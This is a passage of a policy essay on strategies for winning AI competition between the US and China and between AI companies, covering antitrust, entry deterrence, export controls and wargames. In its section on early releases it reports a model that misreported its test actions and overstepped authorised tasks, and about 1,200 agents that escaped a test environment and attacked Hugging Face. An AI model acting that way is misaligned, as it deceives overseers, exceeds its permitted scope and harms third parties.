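A country may also become more willing to negotiate as its lead shrinks. Chinese state media and commentators claimed in July 2026 that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). They had an obvious interest in promoting this explanation, and American officials said they wanted talks because of shared dangers. But if the commentators believed their own explanation, they might advise Beijing to wait for better terms.

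Trump hinted at a modest form of sharing in November, when he suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (HeadTopics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). An offer of old chips would do little to make second place attractive to a government that expects the race to be over by then.

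## Do the six theories work between companies?

Denial and cost imposition work between companies in much the same way as between states, and economists have studied both for decades. Dominance is less final, because a company can win most of a market and then lose it to a better product. Cooperation often pays, but competition law limits what rivals can agree on. Brinkmanship is mostly an analogy. (Devaluing has a commercial form too, the release of open-weight models.)

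CSET treats profit, like military victory, as an outcome that a lead in AI might produce. But several competitors can profit at once, and can even share their profits. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and has a revenue-sharing deal with it until 2030, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own AI models, so each can gain when a competitor does well.

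Companies can't bomb a competitor's data centre, and a court can order them to stop using a strategy that works. Their customers can switch to another supplier and their investors can take their money elsewhere, whereas a government can tax people to pay for a rivalry they dislike.

### Winning the whole market

According to CSET, dominance has been the main American approach to AI among companies as well as in foreign policy. The closest idea in economics is a winner-take-all market, in which one company ends up with nearly all the customers. This often happens because of network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

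Suppose 80 per cent of customers use a product of quality 10 and the rest use a rival of quality 12. If a network effect adds 5 times a product's market share to its value, the leader is worth 10 + 4 = 14 to a customer and the rival 12 + 1 = 13, so customers stay with the worse product. If the network effect adds only 1 times market share, the leader is worth 10.8 and the rival 12.2, so customers leave.

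AI models seem closer to the second case. A model's answers don't get much better because other people use it, and a software company can often change models without rebuilding its product. After launching ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI had by far the best-known chatbot. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic was winning by September 2026 and had been profitable for two quarters in a row. The lead changed within four years, which is poor evidence of a winner-take-all market. Switching may get harder, though, if AI agents accumulate years of a customer's records and working habits.

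Online advertising has stronger network effects, since advertisers and publishers each want to be where the other is. In April 2025 an American court found that Google had illegally acquired and maintained monopolies in advertising technology. American law allows a company to win a market with a better product, but not to get or keep a monopoly by shutting competitors out. In September 2026 the judge refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). She ordered it to let publishers take their data elsewhere and to stop favouring its own tools in bidding, under six years of monitoring. Courts can therefore restrain a dominant company, but they act slowly and may leave it dominant.

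### Cutting off supplies

A company can deny a competitor something it needs by making an exclusive deal with the supplier. In 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with several electric utilities to withhold power from rival producers. *Exclusion and Antitrust* points out that Alcoa bought no electricity from these utilities. It was paying to raise its rivals' costs so that it could charge more for its own aluminium. This was denial if the rivals had no other source of power, and cost imposition if they could buy power elsewhere at a higher price.

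In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Windsurf lost an important supplier but could keep operating, because its coding tool also ran on other developers' models. The sale to OpenAI fell through in July, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers without buying the company.

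A developer can also keep a model from competitors for safety reasons. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a consortium that looks for security flaws in critical infrastructure, gives its members exclusive access to the Mythos Preview model. AI Central reports an argument, made in an April 2026 analysis, that this exclusive access might break competition law. Restricting a model that is very good at finding security flaws is sensible, but it also gives members an advantage over companies outside the consortium, whether Anthropic's main reason was safety or competition.

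Exclusive control of chips would be more damaging, since so few companies make the best ones. But a chipmaker has a good reason to refuse to sell to only one AI developer: it would lose the others' business and depend on a single customer.

### Making competitors pay more

The economic theory closest to cost imposition is in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), which compares raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing. A predatory company sells at a loss until its competitors leave the market, then raises its prices. This is expensive, particularly for a large company, which loses money on more sales than its victims do, and the company may never recover its losses. A company that raises its competitors' costs can gain immediately, even if they stay in the market, because they produce less and the market price rises.

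Their model has one dominant company and many small ones. If the dominant company keeps its output constant and the small ones' cost of producing another unit rises by m, the market price rises by about

m / (1 + e / ((1 − s)f)),

where

- s is the dominant company's market share,
- e is the percentage fall in customers' purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent, and
- f is the percentage rise in the small companies' output when the price rises by 1 per cent.

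The strategy is profitable if it raises the price by more than it raises the dominant company's own average cost. With m = 10, s = 0.5, e = 1 and f = 2, the price rises by 5, so the strategy is profitable if it adds less than 5 to that cost. If customers are more willing to do without the product, so that e is 4, the price rises by only 2.

Salop and Scheffman list several methods, including exclusive deals, research races and product standards. A standard can exclude competitors while costing the company that proposed it almost nothing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* similarly argues that the rules Anthropic's chief executive wants would crush new companies and protect established ones. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Few start-ups could afford $200 million a year.

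Amodei wants the rules to apply to frontier companies, so most start-ups would be exempt. But a start-up would have to bear the cost of complying as it approached the frontier, just when it began to threaten Anthropic. The rules could therefore protect Anthropic from competition even if Amodei proposed them entirely for safety. Their value depends on how much danger they prevent, which has little to do with his motives.

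In a spending race, the extra costs are mostly fixed. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* distinguishes the huge one-time cost of training a model from the recurring cost of running it. Salop and Scheffman's theory mainly concerns recurring costs, while Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* considers fixed costs. If a competitor has to spend $10 billion on training instead of $5 billion, it has no direct reason to charge more for each answer afterward. The leader gains mainly if the higher cost makes the competitor give up or stay out of the market.

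### Can data centres keep competitors out?

The economist Avinash Dixit, who also co-wrote the game-theory study of the Cuban missile crisis, showed in 1980 how an investment can discourage a new competitor. In an earlier version, Dixit (1979) explains that an established company can influence what a newcomer expects to happen after it enters by spending money it can't recover on capacity. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, a set of slides on the 1980 article, traces the idea partly to Schelling's work on credible threats.

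Suppose the market price is 100 minus the number of units sold. Capacity costs 30 per unit and production costs 10 per unit, and a newcomer also pays a fixed cost of 200. If neither company has built capacity yet, each sells 20 units at a price of 60. The newcomer earns a profit of 400 before its fixed cost and 200 after it, so it enters.

Now suppose the established company has already built capacity for 32 units. It has spent the 30 per unit whether or not it uses that capacity, so selling another unit costs it only 10, and it will sell all 32 even if the newcomer arrives. The newcomer's best option is then to sell 14 units at a price of 54. It would earn 14 on each unit, or 196 in total, which doesn't cover the fixed cost, so it stays out. The established company then makes 896, almost as much as the 900 it would make if nobody could challenge it.

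The established company uses all its capacity in this example. In an earlier model by Michael Spence, companies kept idle plants to deter newcomers. But according to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit found that the established company might be better off leaving its spare plant idle even after a newcomer had arrived, so the newcomer had no reason to fear it.

An established company's data centres may not keep a newcomer out for long, even though they seem to suit Dixit's strategy because they are huge and hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the newcomer waits a year and its cost per unit falls from 40 to about 3, it can make roughly 850 after its fixed cost, even if the established company still sells 32 units.

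Some of the savings come from better methods that also work on the established company's existing chips, so its data centre has kept more than a thirteenth of its value. The company can also use that computing power to build a more capable model. Large data centres may therefore discourage competitors that want to match this year's best model, but not those that would be content with last year's. How much this protects the established company depends on how many customers will pay extra for the best model.

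Falling costs are also a reason to delay building. The economist Robert Pindyck points out that a company that invests now loses the chance to wait for better information, which is a real cost of investing. Ruble (2019), in *Preemption with an endogenously sunk cost*, finds that when the price of capital is uncertain, the value of waiting can outweigh the strategic reason to invest. American companies are still building data centres on a huge scale. They may need the capacity for existing customers and see any effect on competitors as an added benefit.

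Newcomers can use large investments too. *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* uses a variation on Dixit's model to show that a newcomer can sometimes drive out the established company by committing to a large capacity. This works when the established company can still avoid some of its fixed costs by leaving. A well-funded company that arrives late could do this in AI, so an early lead in data centres may not last.

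### When investors lose confidence

A company can outspend its competitors only while somebody is willing to pay. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell by 5.5 per cent, leaving it about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

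Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money. If a company worth $1 trillion wants to raise $50 billion by selling shares, it has to issue new ones equal to 5 per cent of those that exist. If its share price first falls by a quarter, it has to issue 6.7 per cent. Lenders may also ask for higher interest, or refuse to lend, if they doubt that a data centre will pay for itself.

This affects some companies far more than others. Google and Microsoft can pay for much of their construction from profits on other products, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on outside investors. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially for stock-market listings in summer 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. A fall in the market could therefore help a company with large profits win a spending race without spending more.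 But even its shareholders can object if they think it is wasting money.

The sell-off is good evidence that finance can limit a strategy of cost imposition, but it is too early to say how much construction it will prevent. AI spending may not have been the only cause of the sell-off.

### Releasing a model early, or not at all

The commercial behaviour most like brinkmanship is releasing a model before the safety work is finished. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that developers usually publish, and published one in August. Outsiders therefore couldn't examine the test results before people started using the model, though the delay doesn't prove that xAI skipped any tests.

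Nobody expected OpenAI or Google to withdraw their own models to make Grok safer, so this was closer to a safety race than to brinkmanship. Much of the danger also falls on people outside the contest. Suppose an early release is worth 10 to a company but carries a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the company 100 and everyone else 400. The company expects to gain 10 and lose 5, so it goes ahead, although the total expected harm is 25. It would wait if a court could make it pay for all the damage.

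OpenAI declined such a risk in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

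Commercial caution could explain much of this. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product, as Clubic reports. A business has little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Waiting also had only a modest downside, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

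Zuckerberg's argument is weaker when the people at risk aren't customers. The swarm of OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, before anyone could buy the model most of them ran on. About 1,200 agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them joined the attack, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The week before it shelved Astra, OpenAI said it would pause training its top models on tasks that involved external tools. That may be better evidence of restraint than the cancelled release, because the company gave up progress to reduce a danger that existed before any sale.

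### Can companies agree to slow down?

Companies can share safety standards, license each other's technology or set up joint safety bodies. Six technology executives signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, including the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord isn't legally enforceable and doesn't require anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

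An agreement to slow down, like the one Amodei proposed in September, would go further. Companies might agree that once a model can break into computers by itself, its developer must pass certain safety tests before continuing development. They could also limit how much computing power they use for training.

The main obstacle is the Sherman Act, the American law against unreasonable restraints of trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and those whose only purpose is to restrict output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. Courts judge other agreements by comparing the benefits with the harm to competition. A joint promise to develop AI more slowly could fall into the first group. Good intentions may not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public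 safety.

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared and the other companies' leaders publicly supported it. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). On that view, OpenAI was free to shelve Astra, but would have acted illegally if it had first got Google to promise to delay a model too. The public statements may not be an agreement, since executives can support an idea without committing their companies to it.

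Lawyers disagree about how much the law needs to change. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said the work could begin without one. By October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse but accepts that properly structured safety talks could be useful.

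Much safety work probably needs no antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to a 2014 government statement that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could presumably tell Google how its agents had escaped a test environment. The statement is much less helpful to companies that want to agree on release dates or the pace of development. They would also have little general guidance, because the government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central.

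Competition law can also protect safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, while working together on cleaner engines, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could similarly misuse a common safety standard by promising each other not to exceed it. A standard that sets only a minimum would leave them free to compete on safety.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law already allows agreements that prevent a catastrophe, because they increase output in the long run. The argument is reasonable, but a company that relied on it would risk years of litigation. Legislation would be safer, since each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

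Companies can influence each other without any agreement. In his November essay, Amodei describes telling recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they had turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. This is his account of his own company, but competition for scarce researchers could plausibly work this way. This influence is better suited to spreading safety tests than to slowing the whole industry, because a company that slows down first may lose customers while it waits for the others to follow.

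## Which theories do the United States and China follow?

Both governments follow more than one theory. American documents set dominance as the goal, but American policy towards China is mostly denial, with a little cooperation. Chinese documents describe using AI throughout the economy and cooperating with other countries. In practice, China also restricts exports, and Chinese companies release free AI models that reduce the value of the American lead. Neither government has publicly explained how its policy would end the competition on terms it could accept.

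### America's race for dominance

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) states the American goal most fully. It begins by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The three officials who signed it called it "our roadmap to victory".

In the plan, the officials give one sentence of causal argument: whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Presumably countries that build on American chips and models will find it expensive to switch. That explains how the United States might win customers, but not how China would respond. China could keep its own standards at home and sell to anyone who wanted an alternative. The officials compare AI to the space race, which the United States won by landing people on the Moon in 1969. But the Soviet Union launched the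 first space station two years later and competed for another two decades. The plan calls its goal dominance, but it is closer to leadership, since China could still compete.

The U.S. measures aimed at China are mostly denial. In AGORA's copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), they include checking the location of advanced chips and controlling components of chipmaking machines as well as whole machines. Friendly countries could buy American chips, models and software as a package, but might face tariffs if they sold China goods that the United States would not sell it.

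The officials warn that if America doesn't meet foreign demand for AI, other countries will turn to its rivals. By the same reasoning, Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips will turn to Huawei. The controls on components may be meant to prevent this by making Huawei's chips harder to manufacture. Much of the plan therefore depends on whether those controls work.

Sales policy has followed both arguments at different times. The halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 fits denial. The United States allowed sales again in the same month as the plan, according to TRT World's *What's Trump's AI action plan*. That decision fits the argument about ecosystems, because Chinese developers would keep building on American technology. An official could defend either policy as a way to win, which suggests that the theory isn't specific enough to guide the choice.

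### The American documents of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on cyber defence that was also meant to keep the United States "the global leader in AI innovation", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's lead (Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026)). In both decisions he treated the lead as worth protecting for its own sake.

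The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) discusses more fully how rivals would respond. It gives a clear example of cost imposition, in which advanced American strike weapons, combined with large numbers of cheaper ones, would push competitors to spend more on air and missile defences and less on weapons that threaten the United States. Andrew Marshall made almost the same argument for bombers. The strategy also warns against contests in which a rival can answer each American move with less effort.

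The strategy includes denial under the heading of resilience. Stronger infrastructure would discourage attacks by "denying the benefits" an attacker expects, a phrase that also covers devaluing. The strategy also supports "cooperative mutual restraint" where it saves money for higher priorities, as with the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space. AI is not among its examples, although officials are supposed to keep assessing where restraint would serve American interests.

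The argument on AGI is that the United States should lead to avoid being surprised, since AGI could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats" at an uncertain date. This is a more modest reason to lead than the 2025 plan's, because a country can guard against surprise by staying near the front, without dominating anyone.

The August strategy leaves open how all this applies to AI competition as a whole. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, points out that the strategy never mentions open-weight models, which the 2025 plan had described as having "geostrategic value". The omission may mean little, since the strategy's lists aren't meant to be complete and the White House science office still had to produce a separate AI plan.

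### China's stated goals

On 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for open-source sharing, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations. A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, set out the "AI Plus" policy, which targets more than 70 per cent uptake of AI agents and AI-enabled devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

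AI Plus covers industry, farming, healthcare, education, transport and public services, according to The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026). The newspaper reports that adoption in major Chinese industries has passed 80 per cent. Such figures depend heavily on how adoption is defined, because a steel company with one chatbot might count as an adopter. Evidence is also needed that adoption raises productivity. If it does, China can get what it wants from AI Plus without the United States losing anything, which is winning in Schelling's sense.

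At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo performance by one country, according to Ma and Zhang's *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The day before, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, had agreed to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Hürriyet Daily News, *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI*, 2026). China also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

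Xi's policy offers cooperation, but mainly to countries other than the United States. If much of the world ran on Chinese open-weight models, an American lead would be worth less and the United States would find it harder to set global standards. That effect is an inference. Xi presented the policy as a way to share the benefits of AI, and he did not explain why the United States would accept rules made in Shanghai.

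China's conduct is less cooperative than the speech. Xi criticised countries for stretching the idea of national security in AI, but three months later his commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI, and China has also used rare earths to pressure American industry. Beijing may see these measures as a response to American controls, and its offer of cooperation could still be sincere. But a foreign government deciding whether to rely on Chinese AI has to consider the measures as well as the offer.

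### Is Beijing racing for AGI?

Some evidence suggests that China is racing to build AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, told officials to attach importance to developing AGI, although the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. China also has far fewer chips than the United States, which would give its government good reason not to announce a race.

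The opposite reading relies on what the Chinese government asks for and measures. AI Plus sets targets for the use of AI, which doesn't require the best models.

CNAS considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and concluded that the truth is a messy mixture of them. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is "not the North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and it might never become one.

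How China uses its scarce chips may be better evidence of its strategy than speeches. A government set on reaching AGI first would probably concentrate the chips in one or two projects and tell the researchers to stop publishing. Currently, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot all build their own models, and several release the weights. This looks more like a government keeping its options open while some of its companies race. A secret project could change this assessment, and outsiders might not notice it for some time.

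China's theory of victory affects which American policies make sense. If Beijing mainly wants wide adoption, it would give up relatively little by accepting limits on the largest training runs, so a deal should be easier. Chip controls would then hurt it mainly by making models expensive to run. If Beijing is racing in secret, a deal without good inspections would be dangerous for the United States.

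### When denial looks like dominance

The United States and China classify American chip controls differently. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The first major controls followed in October. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries of "containment, encirclement and suppression". Sullivan replied the next month that the controls covered a narrow slice of technology and were not a blockade.

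Sullivan described the American aim as denial, while Xi described it as something close to dominance. The disagreement continued under Trump. Many observers took Xi's 2026 speech to be aimed at American efforts to control AI, according to Herald Business' *Xi Jinping attends WAIC for first time* (2026). Xi has reason to exaggerate, since a foreign threat helps justify spending on Chinese chips. But the Action Plan supports his view, since in it Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

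In the earlier model of a rival's decision, denial halved the rival's chance of success and made continuing worth 0. Stopping was worth 10, so the rival stopped. Now suppose that Beijing isn't sure what Washington wants. If Washington wants only denial, stopping is still worth 10. If it wants dominance, stopping is worth −40, because China will have given up its best means of resisting. With w for the chance that American aims are limited, stopping is worth

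10w − 40(1 − w) = 50w − 40.

This is more than 0 only if w is above 0.8. At 70 per cent confidence, stopping is worth −5, so China carries on, even though the controls have affected its prospects just as Washington intended.

Washington could tighten the controls. If China's chance of success fell to 20 per cent, continuing would be worth −10, and 60 per cent confidence would be enough to make it stop. But tighter controls would also look more like dominance to China. If they reduced its confidence from 70 to 55 per cent, stopping would be worth −12.5, which is worse than −10, so China would still continue.

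American talk of dominance also encourages China to replace American chips with its own. Suppose a Chinese chip factory costs 100 to build and earns 20 a year for as long as American controls last. It is worth building only if the controls last more than five years. An investor who expects them to end in three years will wait, but one who believes that Washington wants permanent dominance will build.

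Washington could give some assurance by stating what China would have to do for the controls to be relaxed, but it has not published any such conditions. Advice from outside government can also send mixed signals. CNAS recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, but it also advises Washington to rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Each recommendation is sensible preparation, but a Chinese official could reasonably give more weight to the last two than to the first.

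### Can pressure bring a rival to the table?

Pressure can end a negotiation and later help it succeed. In 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe, while offering to negotiate over them and their Soviet equivalents. When the first missiles arrived in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. Talks resumed in 1985, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power by then, so the agreement was not due to the missiles alone. But the United States had offered since 1981 to cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union gave up its own, so Soviet leaders knew what they could get in return.

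Pressure over AI has not stopped the two governments from talking. In April 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of stealing American AI on an industrial scale (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)), but Trump and Xi still agreed to hold talks the following month. They also met in Shenzhen despite the November rule on rented chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese companies could lead to conflict and wreck progress towards a global framework for AI safety. The talks so far are a weak test of that argument, because meetings about a warning channel have required little of either side. Negotiations over a limit that required major concessions would test it better.

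### The Two Moonshots exercises

RAND has tried to find out how American officials might choose between these approaches in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants played senior officials on the National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for direct government support.

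Participants spent much of their effort finding out whether either claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to judge AI progress at home and abroad, and to have an established way of working with the companies. To speed up American development, they often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulations, and saw a chance to give companies sensitive or even classified data.

Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended accelerating American AI or countering China's progress, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

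The participants also wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether being first would bring a durable advantage. The Action Plan leaves out this question, and these exercises suggest that people who answer it differently will choose different theories.

Each session lasts about two hours, according to Girven, who describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". He says RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 people per session. At that rate, the six runs of Two Moonshots had around 80 places. This is enough to reveal common disagreements and gaps in the government's knowledge, but too few to estimate how likely a real government would be to choose a given response. People may also take more risks when the crisis is imaginary.

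The exercises also can't show whether China is racing, because the organisers wrote a Chinese race into the scenario. A useful variation would keep the American breakthrough but give some groups intelligence that China was concentrating on adopting AI. If those groups were much keener on an agreement, that would show how much the choice depends on judging China's strategy correctly.

### Who gains from the race story?

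Critics argue that technology companies promote the idea of a race because it helps them avoid regulation and get public support. Companies were using China as an argument before AGI became a political issue. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which said breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data while American ones lost the right to train on copyrighted work.

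The companies disagree about how to win the race. Nvidia has argued that selling chips to China keeps developers there dependent on American technology. Anthropic wants tighter controls on those sales, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Each company recommends a policy that also suits its business, so its view of how to win is weak evidence about which policy would work.

The race with China is also useful to politicians because it gives the government a reason to overrule the many Americans who want more AI rules. In November 2025 Trump wrote that without a single federal standard to replace state AI rules, "China will easily catch us". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the remark in support of the order he signed that December against such rules. In a poll reported by the Hindustan Times'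 *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, 71 per cent wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The rivalry is still real. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, China's government set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its armed forces are preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, in which they could face American troops using AI. If Kratsios is right, people in China are also copying American models on a large scale, although he added that the copies are less capable than the originals. Anthropic, too, accepted some losses for its position when it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, reportedly giving up hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

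This evidence supports the claim that there is a serious competitor, but not that one country will win for good. Trump went further when he signed the December order, saying "there's only going to be one winner", according to Greater Kashmir's *Trump signs AI order to curb state rules* (2025). That would be true if the first country to build AGI could stop everyone else from using it or catching up. This assumption is the least certain part of the argument, but it also does the most to justify treating safety rules as dispensable.
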